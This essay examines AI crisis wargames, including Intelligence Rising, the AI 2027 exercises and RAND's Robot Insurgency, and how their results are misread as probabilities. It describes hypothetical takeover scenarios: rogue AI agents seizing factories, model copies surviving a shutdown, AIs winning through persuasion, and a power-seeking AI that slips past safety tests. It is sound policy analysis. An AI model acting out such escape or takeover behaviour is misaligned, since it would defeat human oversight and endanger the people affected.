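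Perla and McGrady cite Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, as a game that persuaded people with a doubtful number. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the epidemic nearly unstoppable. They knew that a low rate could mislead players and a high one could alarm them too much. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, later told Congress of three weeks of "simulated shock, stress, and horror". Perla and McGrady think the rate was far too high, and say that some of the game's assumptions reappeared in exercises about other diseases. Playing the game could not show players which rate was right, since an epidemic half as infectious might have felt just as frightening.

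Perla and McGrady still want leaders to play such games. People easily dismiss an unlikely disaster when preparing for it is expensive, and experiencing its consequences in a game makes it harder to ignore. They recommend that designers choose events for their consequences rather than their relative probabilities. This may be good training, but it deliberately directs players' attention away from probability. Players who come away frightened may have learned how bad an event would be and mistaken that for learning how likely it is.

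### What players and facilitators report

The published evidence from AI crisis games consists almost entirely of impressions. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising write that their concern about the consequences of an AI race has "grown significantly" as a result of running the game, above all about a direct military conflict. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators came to think that a real government in that position would probably feel justified in attacking, because it might see a rival's AI as a threat to its existence.

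This change of mind could have several causes. Watching dozens of groups react to the same pressure may have taught the facilitators something about how people behave. Repeatedly telling the story of a desperate attack may also have made it easier to imagine, as in the election study. And AI advanced quickly over the four years of games, so the facilitators might have grown more worried even without playing. They give no probabilities from before or after the games. Part of their concern is also about how bad a war would be, and that part could have grown without their thinking a war more likely.

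The facilitators came to fear war more, but they also became more willing to accept China "winning" an AI race, especially under an agreement that let Western states keep their autonomy. They describe swinging between pessimism and optimism about humanity's future. If the games had only made one frightening story seem more probable, the facilitators' views would not have changed in all these ways, although that effect could still explain their growing fear of war.

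Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that "big changes" in players' beliefs are possible. They say the game made it normal to discuss transformative AI, and that a concrete path from the present to a very different future often conveyed the size and speed of possible changes better than abstract discussion did. They stress that these are facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and immediately after games. They do not say how many players changed their minds, in which direction, or for how long.

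A proper evaluation was under way. An earlier version of the study, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), cites forthcoming work on the participants by Lara Mani and colleagues, and the 2025 version refers to a separate study, still to come, based on surveys and interviews. The evaluation does not seem to have been published. Mani helped develop the online game, so an evaluation by an outside team would also be useful.

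The evidence from the *AI 2027* exercise is no better. Adler writes that playing a misaligned AI changed how he thinks about AI risk and gave him a sense of what it would be like to succeed as one. That does not necessarily mean he now thinks the risk is higher. No before-and-after survey of players' probability estimates seems to exist for any of the main AI crisis games. The claim that these games inflate players' estimates is therefore an extrapolation from studies of students who imagined elections and diseases, and there is even less evidence that the games correct players' estimates.

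### When a higher estimate is a correction

A higher estimate after a game can be justified. Suppose an official believes that a government can end any AI crisis by cutting the power, and so gives the hidden-copy path from the Washington run a probability of one in 10,000. The official learns from a game why a shutdown could fail, asks engineers about each step and raises the estimate to one in 100. (These numbers are invented.) This hundredfold increase corrects an oversight and doesn't depend on how the run ended, so it would be justified even if the players had won.

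The Istanbul result can also be read this way. The two average estimates are logically inconsistent, but that does not show which one was wrong. The forecasters who considered only the break in relations may not have thought of Poland. If so, their 0.14% was too low, and the longer question reminded the other group of a real route to a crisis. Neither event happened in 1983, but a single year without a break in relations cannot show whether the probability of one was 0.14% or 0.47%.

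The election study is different, because every student already knew that either candidate could win. The closer a game's path is to something its players had already considered, the more we should worry if they raise their probability estimates after playing. An AI safety researcher who has thought about rogue copies for ten years and doubles their estimate after one afternoon is probably reacting to the experience of playing rather than to new information.

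The deliberately fast pace of AI progress in Intelligence Rising proved more accurate than its designers' own forecasts. Players who left an early game expecting faster progress had therefore changed their expectations in the right direction, whatever mix of evidence and drama had persuaded them.

Imagining more than one future may also make people less sure of themselves. In 1993, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which people who worked with several scenarios became less overconfident. People normally give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities, and these participants gave wider ones. Schoemaker argued that scenario planning uses one bias, the appeal of a detailed story, to counteract another. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed something similar in their players, who usually arrived fairly confident about how AI would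 progress and came to appreciate how uncertain it was.

This benefit probably depends on seeing several scenarios. Most players play one run and see one ending, which is more like imagining a Carter victory than comparing futures. Organisers could come closer to Schoemaker's conditions by ending each game by discussing two or three other ways the same run might have gone, including dull ones.

Imagining a scenario can even improve people's sense of a real risk if they are given the facts straight afterwards. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research published in 2021 on perceptions of COVID-19. In the main experiment, some of the 735 participants imagined a scenario involving the virus. Participants then estimated the risk of infection at gatherings and learned the actual figure for their area. Those who had first imagined the scenario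 learned more from the correction, and the benefits were still there one to three weeks later. The method worked because there was a correct figure to give people, and no such figure exists for loss of control.

### How to tell a correction from an inflation

The *AI 2027* exercise could, with few changes, test whether playing through a scenario makes it seem more probable. Dice set the AI's values at the start, so chance decides whether a group plays through a story about a misaligned AI. The roll carries no information about real AI systems. Before and after the game, organisers could ask every player for the probability that the first superhuman AI will have aims its makers did not intend. If players who had met a misaligned AI gave higher answers afterwards than players who had met a friendly one, the difference would come from the experience and not from evidence. The earlier answers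 would show which group had changed its estimate.

The question has to be about the AI's values. Players who have watched a misaligned AI at work might legitimately learn something about what such a system could do, so if they were asked how often misalignment leads to disaster, their answers would mix what they learned with the inflated sense of probability that comes from playing.

This experiment would not need an enormous number of games. Suppose that players' estimates typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, and that the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 5% level. They would need about 100 players in each condition if the players were independent. But players in the same run influence one another. With 12 players per run and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises by a factor of

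1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1,

to about 210 players, or 17 or 18 runs, in each condition. That comes to 35 runs if the dice are evenly balanced, and the AI Futures Project has already held more than 30. A few questions on players' phones before and after each run might have settled the matter.

Organisers could also check whether players' estimates are consistent. After a game, half the players could estimate the probability of losing control of an AI by any route within ten years, and the other half could estimate the probability of losing control within ten years by the route they had just played. If the average for the single route were clearly higher, the players would be repeating the Istanbul forecasters' error. If instead the game had shown players a route they had overlooked, both averages should be higher than before the game, and the average for any route should be at least as high as the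 average for the single route.

Neither test would detect an effect that all the players share, such as a stronger belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon. To detect that, organisers could give a comparison group the same facts and arguments in writing. If players' estimates rose by 15 points and readers' by 5, the extra 10 points would come from play, but the comparison wouldn't show whether play made the players more accurate. To find out, organisers could ask both groups questions that can be settled within a year, such as whether an AI company will report a theft of its model weights, and score their answers against what happens.

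A comparison group also guards against mistaking the effects of news for the effects of a game. In one forecasting project, people sceptical about AI risk and people concerned about it examined each other's arguments. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

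Those small shifts also give a rough idea of how far argument alone might move people. If a four-hour game moved similar sceptics from 0.1% to 5%, either the players would have noticed something that the arguments had not made clear, or the game would have raised their estimates more than the evidence justified. Organisers could start by asking each player which step in the path they now consider more probable, and why, then ask again a month later. If a player's estimate had fallen back by then without any relevant news, that would suggest that much of the rise came from the vividness of the game, although people can forget good reasons too.

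## How reports, articles and debates turn a possible path into a likely one

Far more people read about AI crisis games than play them, usually in one or two sentences of a study, news story or online argument. Changing a few words can turn "this happened in some games" into "this tends to happen". A likelihood claim alone does not show that anyone misread a game, because the writer may have other evidence for it. Checking for a misreading requires comparing the claim with the account of the game behind it.

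### War in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that scenario methods help decision-makers prepare for events that are plausible but not necessarily likely. Yet one of their three research questions is what decision-makers need to know about the impact of AI over the next ten years. That question is about the real world, so they cannot answer it with notes from 43 games alone. The games are better suited to their other two questions, about recurring storylines and how the facilitators changed their minds.

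War comes up in the answers to both. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from getting radically transformative AI, a storyline they call "bad losers." Their example of an attack is a cyber operation in which China and Tencent try to halt Alphabet's research or get into a position to steal it. They describe armed conflict elsewhere, but they do not say how many of these attacks were military and how many were hacking.

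Later, in discussing their changed views, they write that failing to protect AI models and research secrets is "one of the most likely catalysts" of full conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. Both statements are in the version that the journal *Futures* published in 2025. The storyline is about what players did, while the statement about catalysts seems to be about a real race, although it also uses the game's term "endgame phases".

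The games support only part of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the theft of models or secrets was one of the most common events in all the games, and that a theft in the final turn often upset the balance between the rivals. This suggests that theft helped to start conflicts in the game. They also compare theft in the real world today with the situation in 1944. Nazi Germany could not have sent an army to seize Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two centres of the American atomic bomb project, but a modern rival needs no army to steal data. They call a theft on that scale very plausible and "arguably, likely". This argument is about computer security and does not depend on the games. It also does not show that a war would follow the theft.

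Their statement is weaker than it sounds, because it ranks the causes of a war without estimating how likely the war is. As an invented example, if theft would start half of the wars that came out of a real AI race, it would be the leading cause whether the chance of war was 4% or 40%, but the chance of theft starting a war would be 2% in the first case and 20% in the second. The statement also makes an exception for a world in which countries build the AI together, as they built the Large Hadron Collider.

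The claim is most fairly read as the opinion of three people with long experience of the game, since it comes from the part of the study about how their opinions changed. Anyone who cites it as a finding from 43 games overstates the evidence for it.

### What readers took from the study

In March 2025, an Axios article on the 2024 version of the study began by saying that the project "validates growing alarm" among observers who fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe technology. "Validates" is too strong, because a game designed around a race to advanced AI cannot show that such a race will happen. The game does provide evidence about how players behave within that race, since they could have put safety first and often didn't.

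Researchers disagree about whether a race to AGI is already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else. They do not think this is happening yet, though they accept that political talk has moved in that direction.

Axios also writes that governments that see themselves as falling behind "sometimes resort to military action" to stop the one in the lead. The sentence doesn't mention players, but it can only be about teams in a game, because no real government is known to have attacked a rival for this reason. Readers of the whole article can work this out, because the sentence follows "What they found" and a mention of the study, and the article describes people sitting around a table with cards and dice. Someone who read the sentence on its own would probably take it as a fact about real governments.

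TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* handles a similar moment more carefully. It opens in Paris, where 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers are playing a game of Intelligence Rising. The American team has blocked all chip exports to China, which has raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. TIME attributes the odds to the moderator, so readers can see that the odds are one person's ruling in a game.

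A number from the study would be easier to misuse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and that this led China to invade and seize the island's chip factories. This does not mean that a real invasion has a one-in-three chance of happening. Even the in-game frequency needs care, because the designers added a rule for computing power at a participant's request, and such a rule probably makes players think more about chips.

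One online commenter, who admitted to not having read the study, recommended it to somebody who had questions about the game and pasted in the abstract. This could easily have misled people, but the abstract places the study's lessons "in this simulated environment", so everyone in the discussion could see that the lessons came from a game.

### The year in the title of AI 2027

The exercises were one of several inputs to *AI 2027*. On its website, the AI Futures Project also credits forecasts from an outside company, FutureSearch, and comments from hundreds of reviewers. It says that the exercises "informed" the story, but that word doesn't show which events came from a game. An event may be in the story because players kept choosing it, because it was based on a forecast or because the writers thought it made sense.

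The story also influences the game, because the current exercise starts partway through the story. If a new run goes much as the story does, the two are not independent evidence. Suppose a reader gives some path a 10% chance and treats the story as evidence that triples the odds, which raises the chance to 25%. Counting the game as a second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 50%. But if the game only repeats what its designers had already put into the story, the chance should stay at 25%.

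Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite *AI 2027* for its prediction of a race between the United States and China, without mentioning the exercises. They carefully separate forecast from recommendation, writing that the scenario "predicted, not endorsed" the race.

They also call *AI 2027* and forecasts from the heads of AI companies "strong predictions". One of those forecasts is a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner *could* arrive as early as 2026. This turns a possibility claim into a likelihood claim, but no game was involved, so the mistake is not limited to claims drawn from games.

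The title of *AI 2027* has probably caused more confusion than the games have. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its modal year, the single year given the highest probability. A modal year can still be unlikely, as this invented forecast shows.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
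| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 14% | 38% |
| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 9% | 58% |
| Later or never | 42% | |

A forecaster with these beliefs could call 2027 the most likely year and still think that AGI would probably arrive later. The chance that AGI has arrived passes 50% only in 2030, which is the median. "They predict AGI in 2027" would misreport this forecast, and "they think it will probably have arrived by the end of 2027" would be false. The story in *AI 2027* is even less likely, because it requires a long series of particular events as well as a particular date.

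### RAND's robots

Smith and colleagues call AGI "technically credible but uncertain", and write that it remains hypothetical and that people do not agree on what it is. RAND's summary of the exercises offers an "initial view" of issues that officials may face in a similar event.

RAND's researchers wrote the attack into the scenario before anybody played, but a headline such as "RAND warns of robot insurgency" could easily turn it into a forecast. The headline would be accurate in one sense, since "warn" can simply mean to point out a danger. Many readers would still conclude that the researchers had studied the evidence and expected an attack, because a weather forecaster who warns of snow expects snow.

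Smith and colleagues set their games in late 2025 to early 2026 to explore what an AI crisis could look like in the short term. No attack like the one in the scenario happened in that period, but this does not count against them because they never forecast one.

Their report does contain a likelihood claim, but it was one of their reasons for creating the exercises rather than a finding from them. They think the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, and that policy will more likely develop in response to crises. Citing the exercises as evidence for this would be circular, since every exercise begins with a crisis that requires a response.

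Smith and colleagues report that many participants said an effective response to a rogue AI might be "nearly impossible", and they immediately explain that this was because of how far the AI agents had already spread in the scenario. A shorter version could easily drop that explanation, and the remark would then read as a judgement about rogue AI in general rather than about one extreme case.

### Four ways the wording goes wrong

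**Writers drop the starting condition.** Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a race between companies "almost always" develops in their game when all research is public. Axios quotes a line from the 2024 version in which a race "generally emerges between tech firms", with no mention of public research. The omission matters because, as the facilitators themselves observe, AI research has become much more secretive over the past several years. Secrecy keeps companies from knowing how close their rivals are, which might weaken a race or strengthen it.

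**A finding about a game can be restated as a claim about the world.** Gruetzemacher and colleagues report in their results that cooperation between players often led to better outcomes. In their recommendations, they write that "outcomes leading to positive futures almost always require coordination", and they apply this to companies and nations. That sentence does not mention the game, and the recommendations were kept short for readers with little time, who are the least likely to read about the game.

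Cooperation can be necessary for a good ending without making one likely. Suppose rivals cooperate in ten of 40 games. Three of those ten games end well, and none of the other 30 do. Every good ending then required cooperation, but cooperation failed in 70% of the games in which players tried it. A government that read only a recommendation to cooperate might think that a treaty would probably solve the problem.

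**A design choice is later reported as a finding.** Intelligence Rising has an American presidential election every two turns, which the facilitator settles with a dice roll that takes account of conditions such as the state of the economy. The study's table of recurring events lists no comparable rule for a change of leader in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that it is reasonable to think American elections could play a significant role in AI development, and then add that "this is what we observe". Less than two months after the White House changed parties, Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and added, "that's exactly what we're seeing right now".

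Part of this is a real result. Teams that had just gained a new president often broke with the previous strategy, and other teams stopped trusting American promises. But the changes of power came from the rules, and some of the contrast with a steadier China may have too.

RAND's first takeaway has a similar problem. Smith and colleagues write that working out who was behind the attack "emerged as a key analytical need", but they had designed the first turn so that nobody knew. The players showed that their preferred responses to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI were incompatible, so a wrong guess would be harmful.

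**Writers use famous or senior participants in place of evidence.** They rarely argue openly that important players make an outcome likely. They name the players and leave readers to draw that conclusion, which makes the error harder to locate in a single sentence. The AI Futures Project lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its past participants, just after saying that many participants found the exercise useful. That is a fair use of the list, but the list is not a reason to believe any of the endings, because the designers chose the opening and dice rolls determined the AI's values, whoever was playing.

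A summary can also make the players sound more senior than they were. In RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency, 7 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals (top officials), and another 10 were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had no principals, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues publish these numbers and attribute their takeaways to "participants". A journalist who wrote "senior officials concluded" would misdescribe most of them.

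The clearest appeal to a famous name in these sources cites a politician rather than a player. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise decision-makers to consider that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a line they quote from Vladimir Putin. His statement is some evidence of how a leader with nuclear weapons sees the stakes, but no evidence that the claim is true. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do go on to refer to the "perceived stakes".

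These sentences could all have kept to what the games support.

| Published wording | What the games support |
|---|---|
| The project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition (Axios) | In a game built around a race to advanced AI, players often neglected safety, as many observers fear real companies will. |
| Governments "sometimes resort to military action" (Axios) | In some games, teams that had fallen behind attacked the leader, by hacking or by force. |
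| "A race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms" (the 2024 study, in Axios) | When all research in the game was public, the teams playing companies almost always raced. |
| Poor security is "one of the most likely catalysts" of war (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Theft often upset the balance between rivals late in the game. The three facilitators believe that it could also help to start a real war. |
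| Positive futures "almost always require coordination" (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | As the facilitators remember them, nearly all the games that ended well involved cooperation between rivals. |
| American elections matter, and "this is what we observe" (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | The rules included regular American elections, and a change of party often damaged agreements between teams. |
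| Attribution "emerged as a key analytical need" (Smith and colleagues) | Players who did not know the attacker's identity wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. |
| The leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (Putin, in Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | No game supports this. The quotation shows only that at least one national leader has described AI in these terms. |

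Most of the corrected versions would fit in a normal news sentence, so lack of space is a poor reason for not using them. The main obstacle is probably that they are less exciting.

### Accounts that keep the game and the world apart

The same study contains a good example of restraint. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that governments in the game sometimes took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals. They conclude that real governments *may* also become complacent, and that it might take a serious accident to get their attention back. They treat something that sometimes happened in the game as possible in the world, which is about as much as the games can support. CSER, the Cambridge centre where much of the early work on the game took place, is similarly restrained. It presents the game as a way for decision-makers to test their assumptions and get a sense of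 "possible impacts".

The person who played two AI Futures runs, one with a worried American government and one with a worried Chinese government, was also careful about this. In the game, an AI that was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman could take over the world through persuasion. The player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. That doubt is well placed, because a game can treat a leader as persuaded without anybody having to persuade a real one. Experiments that measure how much AI models change people's minds provide direct evidence on the question. More runs would not help if they kept the same assumption about how persuasive AIs are.

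Despite the doubt, the player thought it very possible that AIs would be highly persuasive while following their developers' written rules. On this tentative evidence, the player suggested that developers should perhaps make AIs more willing to accept human correction.

In the same run, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's chip factories suddenly became more important because each month's production now added proportionally more to the remaining stock. If the world's stock of chips equals 40 months of Taiwanese production, a month of new chips adds 2.5% to it. If strikes destroy three-quarters of the stock, a month of production adds 10%. The player pointed out that the same thing could happen without missiles, for example if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip and made the old stock less useful. This is a good way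 to learn from a game, because the player identified a relationship that holds with or without missiles and drew no conclusion from how often they are fired in the game.

Readers can also help by asking how a game was set up. In the discussion that followed, one commenter expected the future to contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, and suspected that the game had only a handful. Someone familiar with the run replied that it had included a great many, but that the five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The exchange may not have settled how concentrated AI will be, but it shows readers that the run's lessons about AIs playing people off against each other depend on an assumption about concentration.

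### Dismissing a path because it came from a game

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a possibility because it came from a game. If someone offers a run as evidence that AIs would win, it is fair to reply that the AI only won because the adjudicator said so, but that is no reason to think AIs would lose. If the run is worthless as evidence, a reader who gave the path a 5% chance beforehand should still give it 5% afterwards. Lowering the figure to zero would mean treating the run as strong evidence against the path.

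An idea's origin matters little once somebody can check it. If an engineer wrote in a security review that copies of a model might survive a shutdown, the company would look into it. The same claim needs the same investigation when it comes from someone playing an AI in a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that playing lets professionals discuss subjects their peers might otherwise consider too speculative or controversial. If they are right, some people were dismissing these possibilities before examining them.

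Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, without using any game, that countries have an incentive to start a war before a rival gets AGI if they believe it will let its owner dominate everybody else. The danger is greater if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI in that way. A sceptic could reasonably say that teams in Intelligence Rising attack each other because the game has victory conditions and is about to end, but dismissing the storyline about war for that reason alone would overlook this argument.

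This claim is conditional, and a sceptic can dispute the condition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves question whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers. But governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so that doubt removes the incentive only if the losing country's leaders share it. Finding out what real governments believe would do more to establish how likely such a war is than running another 43 games.

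## What a possible danger or policy option justifies doing

Governments often have to act before anyone has a good estimate of how likely a danger is. Knowing that a danger is possible, even if remote, may be enough to justify a measure that takes little money or effort, such as a direct line to another country's AI officials. A worldwide halt to AI development would sacrifice so much that only a fairly probable danger could justify it. Games also produce ideas for responding to a crisis, and people can overrate these too, by assuming that a policy that worked in a game would work in a real crisis.

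### Four claims about a policy option

Suppose the player acting as president in an AI crisis game orders every data centre in the country to shut down, and the humans win. Someone who recommends the policy afterwards may be relying on any of four claims.

| Claim | What the run contributes | What would support it outside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has thought of the option | Proof | Nothing more needed |
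| The president could carry it out | The adjudicator allowed it | Legal powers, a list of data centres, staff to send there |
| It would work | The humans won afterwards | Shutdown drills and technical analysis |
| The president would choose it | One player did | Knowledge of real officials and the pressures on them |

An option can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the Washington run that Krueger described, governments chose a worldwide shutdown and carried it out, but it did not save them.

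Early pauses in Intelligence Rising often led to better endings, but real companies and governments may be less willing to pause than the players were. The evidence that pausing works is also weaker than it looks, because the teams chose whether to pause. Those that did may already have trusted one another or known more about AI safety, and might have done well anyway. The designers could test this by requiring a pause in a randomly chosen half of the games and forbidding it in the rest. The result would still depend on how much the rules let extra time improve an AI's chance of being safe.

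### One pause led by Washington and another sought by Beijing

One participant compared two AI Futures runs that also concern a pause but had opposite endings. The first resembled Plan A, the deal that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. The US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected a real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans won easily. In the second run, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. The AIs won easily.

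The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and international influence. If talks failed, it could probably win the race, though at some risk of an AI takeover, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal in the Plan A run, it could not win over even an economic partner such as Brazil, which was afraid to oppose the United States. In the other run, China had nothing to offer an American government that did not share its fears.

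The Plan A run supports the claim that a US government that wanted a pause might be able to get the other countries to join. It cannot show that a US government would choose a pause, because the designers had made the government want one. "Optimal China" suggests that wanting a pause is not enough, because China could propose one but could not bring it about. As a result, no one learned whether a pause would have worked.

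Other explanations are possible. The second run began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. The AI's goals also came from a random draw, which in that run produced an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. A friendlier AI might have changed the ending even if Chinese policy had stayed the same.

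In *AI 2040*, the two governments agree to the deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. When it announced the scenario, the AI Futures Project called this future "plausible enough to aim for", which is a weaker claim than saying governments will choose it.

The AI Futures Project recommends testing any AI policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which it succeeds, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The writers may find that the policy has unpleasant side effects or depends on an event they cannot explain. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such a test cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington would be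 least likely to accept. Friedman also doubts that the governments could carry out the deal even if they agreed to it, because it requires them to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and much of the technology for doing so does not exist yet.

By Friedman's account, the individual authors of Plan A give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and their analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. Together, these figures imply a chance of between

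0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6% and 0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 7.8%

that governments make the deal and it is still in good condition ten years later. This would be a poor basis for predicting the deal, but it does not make recommending it a mistake. A deal that collapsed after eight years would still have bought eight years, and as Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* (2026), delay gives society more time to prepare. Advice can also raise the chance that a government takes an option. The low odds do count against the plan if the same effort could have won support for something more achievable.

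Researchers can ask experts about feasibility without running a game. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a Delphi study from early 2025 in which 24 US-based experts judged 11 categories of measures. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. These experts had little optimism about the feasibility or desirability of most measures, and they became more sceptical from round to round. Their answers are also opinions, but they directly address whether a measure is feasible, which a player's choice to use it does not establish.

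### What players wanted during RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The game took two hours and required no preparation, so RAND could repeat it with different groups. A facilitator played the national security adviser, who chaired the meeting, and an expert briefed the players at the start of each of the two turns. RAND analysts later reviewed the notes to identify the judgments the players' decisions had depended on and the capabilities and plans the players had lacked. The notes covered needs implied in discussion as well as those players stated, so some of the requests are partly the analysts' interpretation.

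In the first turn, players had to plan for several possible attackers. Smith and colleagues report that players would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and moved to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. Because they could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, they also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

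Players learned in the second turn that rogue AI agents were responsible. By then, the agents had begun to take over factories and were not communicating with anyone. By the end of the four runs, players had requested seven main capabilities.

| Capability | Why players wanted it |
|---|---|
| Shutting down selected machines and infrastructure, together with the companies that make and run them | They doubted that the government could do this, and did not know which systems were most at risk |
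| Analysing AI models and cyberattacks quickly, including who was behind an attack and whether it was deliberate | The right response depended on the answer |
| Deterring other states | China or another rival might exploit the crisis |
| Counterattacking a rogue AI | All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how |
| Secure communications | One group realised that the AI had probably compromised ordinary networks |
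| Backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care | The originals might be beyond recovery |
| A back channel to China about rogue AI | All four groups considered international cooperation vital |

The players also wanted five response plans, which RAND calls playbooks. These would cover public messaging, diplomacy, the shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure, continued AI research for cyberdefence during an attack, and rules of engagement for this new kind of opponent. The two groups that discussed public messaging could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players wanted people to destroy machines that might become dangerous, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

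The players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the RAND report, later examined the most extreme of these ideas in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the analysis found none of the three reliable. The exercise had shown that people under pressure would turn to such a weapon, but a technical study was needed to assess whether it would work.

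Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities supplied, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. Comparing the old and new runs could show whether groups make better decisions with this information, but not whether a real agency could identify an attacker so quickly, because the designers would tell the players the answer.

### Criminals with a national AI model

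*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three similar exercises that RAND's European branch held with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a national cabinet facing a crisis that involved no loss of control. Criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer had the government's public backing and funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an open-weight competitor appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the leverage it had through FlowGPT's developer.

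The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a crisis. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. International negotiations were too slow to help.

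The priorities from the sessions follow closely from these difficulties and include escalation thresholds agreed in advance, regular reviews of cyberdefences, government experts who can evaluate a model independently, and international arrangements that can start working quickly. The officials also found it more useful to give specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk than to stay silent or issue a general warning to the public. Governments could get more information from developers by attaching conditions to public funding and contracts.

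### Finding a missing plan without knowing the odds

None of these exercises estimated how likely its crisis was, and they did not need to in order to find gaps in preparation. A fire drill can reveal that an emergency exit is locked, however unlikely a fire is. Similarly, a crisis exercise can reveal that a government currently has no agreed threshold for an AI emergency. That finding holds even if the designers scripted the crisis, because it is about the government rather than the AI.

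Somebody still has to check the finding outside the game. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran an exercise in Washington about a possible loss of control at an AI company. In the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), a participant, Peter Huang, says that there is "no plan, no manual" for such events, and that writing one to cover every threat seems impossible. Huang may be right, but a participant can easily be unaware of a plan held in another department or in a classified file. A few enquiries to the agencies concerned would give better evidence than another exercise.

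Some gaps can be found without running a game. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The European officials found almost the same gap a year later, in a game about a crisis caused by criminals. The two reports are not fully independent, because Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both. But anyone can confirm the finding by reading the companies' safety frameworks.

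A list of gaps is a poor guide to which ones are worth closing. Players who face uncontrolled AI agents and are then asked what they lack will ask for a lot, and players in RAND's exercises did not have to fit their requests within a budget. A different scenario would have produced a different list. Every government also lacks plans for many crises that no game has covered, and most of those plans would not be worth writing.

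### The probability a measure needs

A measure pays for itself if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let p be the probability of the danger during the period the measure covers, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss the measure would avert, and C the cost. The measure is worth taking if

p × L × r > C, or p > C / (L × r).

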